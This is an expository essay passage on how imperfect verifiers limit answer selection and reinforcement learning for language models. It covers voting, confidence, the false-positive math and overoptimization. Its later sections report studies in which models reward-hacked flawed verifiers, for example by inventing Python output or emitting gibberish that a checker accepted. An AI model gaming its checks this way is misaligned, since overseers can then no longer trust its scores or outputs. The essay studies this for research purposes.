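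In the essay's own scenario, however, the user is the verifier, giving a thumbs up or thumbs down at the end of the week, and the developer distils only the approved sessions. One verdict a week takes little effort, but it is crude, because a user who likes a report without noticing the error in it will approve the session that produced the error.

### Agreement, confidence and sharpening

The methods that come closest to having no verifier use only the model's own outputs. The trainer can sample many answers to a question, treat the most common one as correct, and run reinforcement learning as usual. This works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gets a question right 40% of the time and its mistakes are scattered, training on the most common answer can raise its accuracy on that question towards 100%.

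Treating a model's most common answer as correct can reward errors. If four sampled answers to 17 × 24 are 398, 398, 408 and 418, the answer key becomes 398. The two wrong answers that agree each get an advantage of 1, and the correct answer, 408, gets −1. This method also requires answers that a program can compare, so it can't be used directly on essays or most code.

For free-form work, the trainer can use the model's confidence instead, meaning how strongly its probabilities favour some tokens over others. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, using programming problems and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Overall, the model was more confident in its correct programs. But confidence was misleading on the problems where the model had most to learn, those it solved less than 20% of the time. On these, confidence averaged 9.03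 for wrong programs and 8.79 for correct ones.

Confidence was still a useful signal. Kong and colleagues picked programs whose reasoning began with low confidence and ended with high confidence, on the theory that a good solver considers alternatives first. This raised accuracy across the whole set from 65.7% to 69.7%.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes self-improvement as *sharpening*. Self-training can make a model reliably give the answer that it already rates highest, but it can't create information that the model lacks.

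A model doesn't do this automatically, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it begins a solution with "Since" 60% of the time and "Note" 40% of the time. After "Since" it is torn equally between four continuations, while after "Note" it always continues the same way. Each solution that begins with "Since" then has a probability of 15%, and the one that begins with "Note" has 40%. Picking the likeliest token at each step leads to a 15% solution. In general, finding the likeliest complete response can be extremely hard, but computing the probability of a given response is easy. In that sense the model can act as its own verifier. (Whether checking is easier than producing in a more practical sense is a separate question.)

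Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each problem, kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, and trained the model on those responses. Compared with picking the most likely token at each step, this improved the accuracy of Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-Mini by 19% in relative terms on competition mathematics, but by only 2% on grade-school problems. They used the best checkpoint from each run, so an outside measure may have contributed to these gains.

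Huang and colleagues also show how many samples sharpening requires. If the model's top-rated response has a probability of 1%, the trainer needs on the order of 100 samples to find it. If the probability is one in a billion, sampling is impractical. They prove that no method limited to sampling responses and reading their probabilities can avoid this requirement in general, although a method that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid it for some kinds of model.

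Even a perfectly sharpened model is only as good as its own ratings. In some tests where a model selected among its own answers, accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. This happened either because the model was too weak to rate its answers well or because short responses have higher probabilities, which led it to prefer answers that skipped the reasoning.

### What remains of the premise

A model could in principle get much better at mathematics without new information, because every theorem of number theory follows from axioms that any large model has read. But it will also make mistakes, and in pure self-training nothing outside the model corrects them. A proof checker would reject a false lemma the first time, but if the model already gives a false lemma high probability, sharpening raises that probability further.

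The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. To keep improving for long, models need some outside source of information about which work is right, but a separate verifier need not score every attempt. This weaker premise gives the bottleneck argument less support, because exam questions with short answers already exist in most subjects, and collecting more of them may be easier than building a reliable judge.

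Reference answers exist only for questions that people have already answered. Nobody can supply a reference proof of an open conjecture, but Lean can check a proof that no person has seen. Methods that replace a verifier with known answers are therefore more useful for bringing models up to expert level across many fields than for taking them beyond it.

Learning on the job might be an exception, because the record of a week's work contains more than judgments of that work. It also contains facts, such as where a company keeps its contracts or why its last product launch failed. The discouraging results on self-distillation don't settle whether a model can improve this way. The solution to one contest problem is little help with the next, so the student model would have gained little by absorbing it, whereas facts about a company stay useful from one task to another. But knowing more about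 the company isn't enough for the model to judge whether its next launch plan is any good.

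## How much selecting among answers gains when the checker makes mistakes

The second premise of the bottleneck argument is that the gain from scoring depends on how well the score separates good work from bad. Selecting among sampled answers is the simplest test of this because it involves no training.

### Coverage and the selection gap

*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one of the sampled candidates is right. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that coverage keeps rising over a huge range of sample sizes. They gave an open DeepSeek model up to 250 attempts at each of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite. It fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. On competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt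 to 7.1% with 10,000. Coverage c after k samples often fitted the curve c ≈ exp(ak^b), where a and b depend on the model and the task.

Coverage rises slowly because problems differ so much in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) uses the model's success rate on each problem to calculate that ten attempts give only 61% coverage, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

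High coverage is only useful if someone can tell which candidate is right. Brown and colleagues checked the software bug fixes with each project's own tests, which a user with a new bug may not have. For mathematics, they tried selecting answers by majority vote and with a reward model. When the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The *selection gap*, coverage minus the accuracy of the selected answers, was 57 points at 10,000 samples.

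Some of that gap may be luck, since many competition answers are small whole numbers and 10,000 attempts will hit some of them by accident. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and found it valid in over 90% of cases, but those answers were to grade-school problems, not the harder ones that produced the 57-point gap.

Voting stops improving accuracy when a common mistake outvotes a rarer right answer, because more samples only make that result more certain. Bay and Yearick (2026) conclude in *When More Sampling Hurts* that a vote settles within a few dozen samples. After that, its accuracy is the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right.

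### The accuracy of an accepted answer

A verifier that judges each candidate separately can pick out a rare right answer, but it will also accept some wrong ones. Let p be the generator's success rate on a problem, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts (its false positive rate). A fraction pt of all candidates are right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted, so

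$$\text{accuracy of an accepted answer} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

With t = 0.9, this gives:

| Generator's success rate | f = 0.1 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 69% | 96% | 99.6% |
| p = 0.01 | 8% | 48% | 90% |

A verifier that rejects 90% of wrong answers can still accept mostly wrong ones if the generator is rarely right. Suppose the generator is right 1% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers. Out of 1,000 candidates, 10 are right and 990 are wrong. The verifier accepts 9 of the right ones and 99 of the wrong ones, so more than nine in ten accepted answers are wrong.

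Sampling until the verifier accepts something can't get past this limit. Each new candidate comes from the same mixture, so a rejection delays acceptance without changing the chance that the accepted answer is right. For a budget of N samples, Iyengar shows that the chance of ending with a right answer is the accuracy from the formula times the chance that the verifier accepts anything. With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the chance of ending with a right answer is 54% after 5 samples, 66% after 10 and 69% after 20. Drawing more samples leaves it at 69%, even though coverage has already reached 99%.

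The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, because acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f. For accepted answers to be 90% reliable, those odds must reach 9 to 1. With t = 0.9, f can be at most 0.025 for a problem that the generator solves 20% of the time, about 0.001 at a 1% success rate, and about 0.0001 at 0.1%. The tolerable false positive rate shrinks roughly in proportion to the success rate, so the hardest problems, where repeated sampling would otherwise help most, need the strictest verifiers.

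False negatives do much less harm. Suppose a stricter verifier rejects half of all right answers but accepts only 1% of wrong ones. At p = 0.2, 93% of the answers it accepts are right, compared with 69% for the verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, but it needs about nine samples per accepted answer instead of four. A proof checker is an extreme case, since it accepts practically no invalid proofs and a rejected proof only requires another attempt.

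False positives also matter less when N is small. Iyengar proves that they lower the chance of success by at most N times f, so with 10 samples and f = 0.001 the loss is at most one percentage point. A verifier can therefore seem nearly perfect in a small trial but become the main constraint with many more samples.

One remedy is to check each answer several times and accept only those that pass every check. Suppose each check accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the checks made independent mistakes, three of them would accept 73% of right answers and only 0.1% of wrong ones. When 1% of all answers are right, 88% of accepted answers would then be right, compared with 8% after a single check.

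Real checks tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. Even if each judge had independently accepted half of all wrong answers at random, only 14% would have been accepted by that many.

A majority vote among judges can make accepted answers less reliable. Suppose 20% of answers are right (p = 0.2), and judges accept right answers 90% of the time. A fifth of the wrong answers are plausible enough to fool a judge 60% of the time, and the rest never fool one. A single judge's accepted answers are then right 65% of the time. With a very large panel, the majority accepts every right answer but also every plausible wrong one, so only 56% of accepted answers are right. Iyengar found that real judges met the condition for this decline on the mathematics problems but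 not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

More tests don't necessarily help either, because they may all share the mistake they are supposed to catch. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a model wrote tests to choose among 64 candidate programs when the task came with a false premise. Going from 5 tests to 30 barely changed how often the tests picked a wrong program when a right one was available on one set of problems, and reduced it only modestly on another.

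Voting among the *accepted* answers can do better than the formula if the remaining wrong answers differ from one another. But voting requires answers that a program can compare, and it fails when the checker keeps accepting the same plausible mistake.

### Weak generators and repeated attempts

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this limit on programs. They used the original tests from two sets of short Python problems as the verifier and much larger test suites for the same problems as ground truth. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often, so for several of these models, even unlimited attempts couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models.

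The formula predicts part of this result, because accepted answers get less reliable as p falls even when f stays the same. But f changes too. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which tested 14 open models and GPT-4o on 12 benchmarks, found that LLM verifiers detect a weak generator's errors more easily than a strong one's. Iyengar likewise found that verifiers accepted a larger share of the wrong programs when the generator was stronger, on three sets of programming problems.

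These findings support the third premise of the bottleneck argument, that mistakes get harder to detect as generators improve. But accepted work can still get more reliable, because a better generator also makes fewer mistakes. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, the stronger models' higher success rates more than made up for any added difficulty in detecting their mistakes. A flawed verifier limits what selection can achieve with a given generator, but a better generator raises that limit.

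Stroebl and colleagues also found that it can be better to stop sampling early, even when computing is free. Their measurements for Llama 3.1 8B show why. They class 58% of the tasks as easy for this model, which solves them 87% of the time, and the rest as hard, which it solves 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of incorrect ones. By the formula, an accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one.

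The verifier accepts a program for most of the easy tasks on the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks. With these numbers, a program accepted on the first attempt is right 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If shipping a wrong program does as much harm as shipping a right one does good, the user does better to stop after two attempts. In the experiments themselves, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown.

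This advice depends on what the user loses by giving up. A user who can hand the task to a competent programmer should stop early, but someone who will otherwise get nothing, and can easily discard a bad program, may as well continue. The tests also checked too little, and much of the effect came from the tasks with the weakest tests.

### When errors act as a discount

Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and the user keeps the candidate with the highest score. Under some assumptions, the ceiling then disappears. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, assume that the true quality G and the verifier's score P both follow normal distributions, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation ρ. The quality of a candidate then splits into a part that its score predicts and a part that it doesn't:

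$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

Z is random noise, unrelated to any candidate's score. Choosing the highest score therefore favours neither high nor low values of Z, and Z averages 0 for the chosen candidate. Its expected quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[\max P]$$

A perfect verifier has ρ = 1, so a flawed one gains exactly ρ times as much from the same candidates. In standard deviations of quality, the gains over picking at random are:

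| Candidates | Perfect verifier | Verifier with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

The flawed verifier needs 1,000 candidates to match the gain a perfect one gets from about 12, but its gain never stops growing as more candidates are added.

Reddy and Karmakar checked the result by simulation, with 20,000 trials per setting. With 4,096 candidates, a verifier with ρ = 0.5 achieved 50.2% of the perfect verifier's gain. The simulated candidates came from the same normal distributions that the proof assumes, so the simulation confirms the algebra but isn't evidence about real verifiers.

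Two of the assumptions often fail. The first is that there is always a better candidate to find, but on a mathematics problem, no answer is better than a correct one. The second is that the score is as informative among the highest-scoring candidates as among the rest. Selection picks only from these top candidates, and some may be there because the verifier scored them too high.

Reddy and Karmakar saw this in an artificial programming language, where they could run every program to get its true score. They first used a simple verifier based only on surface features, whose scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with the true scores. When it selected from 4,096 candidates, its choices scored only 32% as high as the best candidate, and the gains had stopped at around 256 candidates. In a smaller language, the true quality of a similar verifier's choices peaked near 512 candidates and then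 fell. With a stronger verifier, which had a correlation of about 0.77, the selected programs kept improving up to 4,096 candidates.

The rule can also be too pessimistic. LLM judges grading real Python programs had a correlation of only 0.12 with the test results, but when they chose among 32 candidates, their choices earned 74% of the best candidate's score. That figure overstates the judges' skill, because even a random choice would earn part of the best score. Correlation across all candidates evidently doesn't predict well how accurately a verifier ranks the top few.

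### The verifier's error curve

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out when a flawed verifier caps the accuracy that selection can reach and when it only reduces the gain. The theory covers answers that are either right or wrong. A user can turn the verifier's scores into verdicts by accepting every answer that scores above some threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both f and t, and plotting t against f for every threshold gives the verifier's *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). For a given question, this curve and the generator's success rate completely determine the accuracy of best-of-N selection and of sampling until acceptance.

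As the user samples more and raises the threshold, f approaches zero. If t does too, accuracy approaches

$$\frac{mp}{mp + (1-p)}$$

where m is the slope of the curve at its starting point, which is the ratio t/f among the very highest scores. This is the accepted-answer formula again, applied to the strictest possible threshold. If m is finite, there is a ceiling. If t/f keeps growing as the threshold rises, there is none.

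Normally distributed scores can avoid the ceiling. Suppose p = 0.2 and right answers score one point higher than wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of one point in each group:

| Threshold above the average wrong answer | t | f | Accuracy of accepted answers | Samples per accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 50% | 16% | 44% | 4 |
| 2 points | 16% | 2.3% | 64% | 20 |
| 3 points | 2.3% | 0.13% | 81% | 180 |
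| 4 points | 0.13% | 0.003% | 91% | 3,400 |

When an LLM judge marks answers out of ten, the strictest rule a user can set is to accept only tens, so accuracy can't rise above the share of tens that are right. Dorner and colleagues averaged five gradings of the same answer, which gives a finer scale, but averaging doesn't help with a wrong answer that gets a ten every time.

The theory also implies that results with few samples don't predict results with many. Accuracy depends on whether the few answers the verifier rejects are wrong when the threshold is low, and on whether the few it accepts are right when the threshold is high. A verifier can be good at one and bad at the other. When Dorner and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to one grade-school problem from a small Qwen3 model, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same across verifiers up to three candidates and then diverged. On the full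 set of problems, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters also performed equally well at first and differed only as the number of samples grew.

For well-behaved curves, sampling until the checker accepts an answer is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, since it can stop as soon as a good candidate appears. The choice of method matters less in the long run because both approach the same limit in accuracy as the number of samples grows.

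That limit may also apply to training. Dorner and colleagues consider training a model on a verifier's accept-or-reject verdicts, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They prove that as this penalty shrinks to zero, the ideal trained model gives the same mix of answers to a given question as sampling from the starting model until the verifier accepts an answer. Actual training may not reach this ideal, and training on one question can also raise a model's success rate on others.

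### Gains measured in 2026

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested five inexpensive models on 350 tasks in mathematics, programming and computer use. On the mathematics and programming problems, each model wrote three candidates and then chose one itself. Because the researchers saved the candidates, they could also try other ways of choosing among them. The programming results cover 100 problems for each of the five models:

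| Method | Correct programs out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 419 |
| The model chooses among three | 376 |
| The same, but keep the first program if the model makes no usable choice | 437 |
| Keep the program that passes most of the problem's public examples | 453 |
| A perfect choice among the three | 457 |

This is unusually direct evidence that the gain depends on the verifier, because the last four rows use the same candidates. It also shows that a simple verifier can work well. The public examples, which are the few sample inputs and outputs printed with each problem, were enough to close almost the whole selection gap. Much of the models' own poor performance as verifiers came from failing to return a usable choice, rather than from bad judgement.

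In mathematics, where there were no examples to run, letting the model choose among three answers raised accuracy by 4.0 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.7. A majority vote did about as well. One model, Qwen3-Next, produced a correct answer to 38 of the 60 problems but chose a correct answer for only 30.

Extra computation brought no average gain on the computer-use tasks. Actions there had lasting effects, so a model had to choose among plans before acting and couldn't complete the task several times and keep the best result. For two of the models, most runs on the office-style tasks broke down before carrying out any plan, so these results don't show whether choosing among plans would help if the software worked reliably.

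These gains come from choosing among three candidates and can't be extrapolated to thousands. At this scale, though, money was often better spent on a stronger generator than on selecting among a weaker one's answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best of the inexpensive models at mathematics, went from 46 to 52 correct answers out of 60 by choosing among three, at about 18 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 57 right with one attempt per problem, at about 10 cents each.

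## What happens when a model is trained against a flawed verifier

If a verifier accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, each training update makes the model produce that kind more often, and the false positive rate can climb from a few per cent to nearly 100% without any change to the verifier. When a user only selects among answers with the verifier, the model doesn't change, so the verifier errs on a given question at the same rate however many samples the user draws.

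Reward hacking usually develops when a model occasionally makes a mistake that the verifier accepts, and training reinforces the mistake until the model makes it regularly. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to cheat. To measure the effect, researchers need a second, better verifier, so that they can compare the score used in training with the true score. In mild cases, the true score stops rising. In severe cases, it falls while the training score keeps rising, which researchers call *overoptimization*.

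### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimization continues. Paying people to grade answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they trained a language model to score well with a proxy and checked its answers against the gold score.

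The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. In reinforcement learning, the gold score R followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here d measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly the proxy's mistakes reduce them.

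The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at d ≈ 2.7, with a gold score of about 1.4. If β is 0.4, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, with a gold score of about 1.8. Larger proxies had about the same α but a lower β, so training could go on for longer and reached a higher peak. More preference data also helped, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

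Best-of-N selection produced a similar rise and fall. Reddy and Karmakar's discount rule can't explain the fall, because under that rule noise in the score shrinks the gain but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the model keeps lengthening its answers after the extra words stop helping.

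One result counts against the idea that better generators are harder to check. The gold score of a language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as that of a model with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. But Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

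The gold score was also only another model's output, so the experiment leaves out any difference between that score and what people want. The pattern seems fairly general, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate proxy.

### Why random errors may only slow training

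A proxy reward model that misjudges an answer gives it the same wrong score every time. Suppose instead that the verifier errs at random on each verdict. Let p again be the generator's success rate, and let t and f be the shares of right and wrong answers, respectively, that the verifier accepts. The average score is pt + (1 − p)f. Right answers score (1 − p)(t − f) above this on average, and wrong answers score p(t − f) below it. Training therefore favours right answers on average as long as t is larger than f.

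*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses what this means for GRPO, using J = t − f, known as Youden's index. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero. If J is 0, the model drifts without improving, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. The size of J affects only how fast this happens, so training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier but reaches the same result.

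This condition is much easier to meet than the one for selection. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and the generator is right 20% of the time. Only 31% of accepted answers are right, so a user who relies on a single verdict would get little from this verifier. But J is 0.4, so training should still work, because it averages over many verdicts and random errors largely cancel out.

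Rad and colleagues tested this on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, which solved 12.8% of them before training. They flipped correct verdicts at random and trained for 1,410 steps:

| Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
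| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The change at J = 0 is clear. The claim that noise affects only speed has less support, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped.

The table also shows that false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J. This probably has to do with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. At the model's starting success rate, the strict verifier with J = 0.3 accepted only about 4% of all answers, so the scores varied little and the division gave each acceptance a large weight. The lenient verifier accepted about 74%. By Rad and colleagues' formula, the average advantage of right answers over wrong ones was therefore more than twice as large with the strict verifier as with the lenient one.

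Random errors can also lower the model's final accuracy. Rad and colleagues show that if training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, it settles where the penalty balances the reward. A noisier verifier gives a weaker reward signal, so the model settles at a lower accuracy, and longer training doesn't raise it.

### How much noise is harmless

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported the most optimistic result in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They flipped 40% of the rewards while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, and its accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when the rewards were accurate.

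But they also got above 70% by rewarding phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking any answers. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the model using abilities it already had, and even a very poor verifier can encourage that. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether a poor verifier can teach a model something new. Gupta and Joshi add that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when only 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

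Other researchers found larger losses from random errors. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in the experiments of *Noise-corrected GRPO*, depending on the model, though part of this may come from the training set-up. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the verifier as a noisy channel with separate rates for the two kinds of error, and corrects the training signal for those rates. One of its corrections needs only the false negative rate, which a developer can estimate by having a small model recheck about 10% of rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, this correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the team had deliberately added false negatives tied to the answer's format. With real verifiers, the corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

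Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that the optimists trained models on data with fewer errors than they believed. Earlier researchers had reported large gains from an answer key that was supposedly 100% wrong, but when Zhu and Kang checked 20 of its answers, 8 were right. They removed every correct answer they could find, 16.4% of the total, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. It scored 9 points lower on a standard mathematics test than the same model trained on a correct key, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

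The remaining wrong answers had come from the same model, so it could easily reproduce them and earned about two and a half times as much reward as with the correct key. Cai and colleagues' correction did not help, even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates.

Zhu and Kang got a similar result with mistakes made by people. They took 600 tasks from a popular dataset in which a model turns a question into a database query, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models trained on the original tasks had accuracy 5.7% to 12.1% lower than when trained on the corrected ones.

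Whether an error repeats explains most of the disagreement. A wrong answer key is wrong every time the question comes up. If the key lists the model's most common mistake as correct, that mistake always scores 1 and the right answer always scores 0, so J is negative for that question and more training entrenches the mistake. The limit that Dorner and colleagues derived for training also concerns fixed verdicts, so it doesn't contradict Rad and colleagues' result for random ones.

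### Planting errors in a perfect verifier

Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of repeatable errors directly by training a model to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, so the team could add a chosen error to the training verifier and still measure how often the model was right.

They used two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, and trained each for up to 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 new problems per step. They set the difficulty so that both models began at about 20% accuracy and could reach about 90% with a perfect verifier. These are the shares of new problems that the trained models got right:

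| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common way of displaying formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
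| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and the formatting error mostly caused *delay*, in which the model learned more slowly but came close to the accuracy reached with perfect verification. However, OLMo with half of its right answers rejected was still 13.5 points behind at the end, so "delay" understates the effect in that case. Accepting near-misses or "Certainly" caused a *plateau*, in which accuracy rose and then stuck well below that level, while accepting "python" caused *collapse*.

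Training with those verifiers improved the Qwen model less than the plateaus suggest. Sampling less randomly from the untrained model raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%, so training added perhaps 11 to 16 points beyond that.

The team got similar patterns with two other training algorithms, with three random seeds, and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They have not shown the same range of outcomes on tasks other than arithmetic.

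### Why near-misses and "python" had different effects

A model has to do most of a calculation correctly to get within 10% of the right answer, so rewarding near-misses taught the models some arithmetic. But by about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every answer. All four answers to a problem then got the same score, so training stalled, though nothing pushed the models to unlearn what they knew.

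The models similarly learned to open with "Certainly" and then solved the problem step by step as before. With "python", they instead wrote Python code, which they could not run, and made up its output. For the sum above, one model wrote sensible-looking code and then gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The verifier accepted such answers, so training replaced step-by-step arithmetic with invented results.

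Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call *conditional advantage*. They compute each answer's advantage using the true scores, then average it over the answers that contain the trigger. In the 17 × 24 example, a word that appeared only in the right answer would have a conditional advantage of 1.73, and a word that appeared only in one of the wrong answers would have −0.58.

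They then trained dozens of models with different three-word phrases as triggers. The outcome depended on the phrase's conditional advantage and on how often the model used the phrase before training. Four examples show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
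| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that tended to appear in right answers became more common as the model gave more right answers, until the verifier accepted nearly everything and the model stopped improving. "Reason step by" tended to appear in wrong answers. It was part of the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt endlessly instead of answering. "Let me verify" was just as strongly associated with wrong answers but rarer, and the model apparently learned to solve the problems before the phrase could become common. That model ended up about as accurate as one trained with a perfect verifier.

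The verifier's initial error rate therefore doesn't predict the outcome well. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did limited damage, while the "python" error, which was rare at first, ruined both models. In another test, the team accepted near-misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of accepted mistakes, so the verifier started out strictly more accurate, but the results were worse than when it accepted near-misses on both sides, especially for OLMo. When the verifier accepts mistakes on both sides, the right answer is still in the middle of the range, but a one-sided range pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate.

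The outcome also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so training with the same flawed verifier worked as well as training with a perfect one. The base models didn't exploit "python" either when the verifier accepted it only half the time, because right answers then scored more reliably.

### More accurate verifiers that were worse to train against

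Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers that developers use for mathematics. When rule-based answer-key programs accepted an answer, it was almost always correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They rejected a larger share of correct answers when the generator was stronger, apparently because the problems that only strong generators solve have answers that are harder to match by rule. This somewhat supports the premise that checking gets harder as generators improve, although the errors that increased here were false negatives.

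One remedy is to have a language model recheck each answer that the rules reject. Training with rules alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics tests from 41.0% to 55.0%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model added as a second checker, training raised it to 57.3%.

Huang and colleagues then trained that small checker to verify answers. On a fixed set of hard cases, it recognized 62% of right answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. But training a model against it gave worse results. After about 450 iterations, the training score rose sharply, while the true score, which the team estimated with GPT-4o, later fell steeply. The generator had learned to output a single opening brace or a long string of gibberish, which the checker accepted. Even the best version of the model from before the collapse averaged only 55.6%.

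A checker called xVerify was even more accurate than the hacked one, and its scores stayed within 0.004 of the true ones throughout training, so accuracy itself was not the problem. xVerify gives its verdict directly, whereas the hacked checker wrote out its reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suspect that this reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to influence the verdict. A fixed test set can't show how a checker handles answers that nobody would have thought to include, such as a single brace.

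The untrained checker also accepted about 22% of wrong answers when Huang and colleagues added misleading openings to them, but the generator never exploited this weakness in training. They think the generator was too weak to find it. If so, a verifier that is safe today could fail with a stronger generator, contrary to what Gao and colleagues saw with their two model sizes.

Developers can't always avoid the risk by using rule-based verifiers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier became much more important when the training answers were hard to check. But models used as judges can also fail badly. Gupta and Joshi describe one training run in which 94% of the generator's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve answers that opened that way. In another study, five of the ten runs on a mathematics dataset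 collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### Which errors cause a ceiling

False negatives usually only delay learning, because the model can look for a form of right answer that the verifier accepts. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme verifier that rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept using English but added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic. False negatives limit what a model can learn when the verifier accepts no form of the right answer, for example if it rejects every answer in a whole field.

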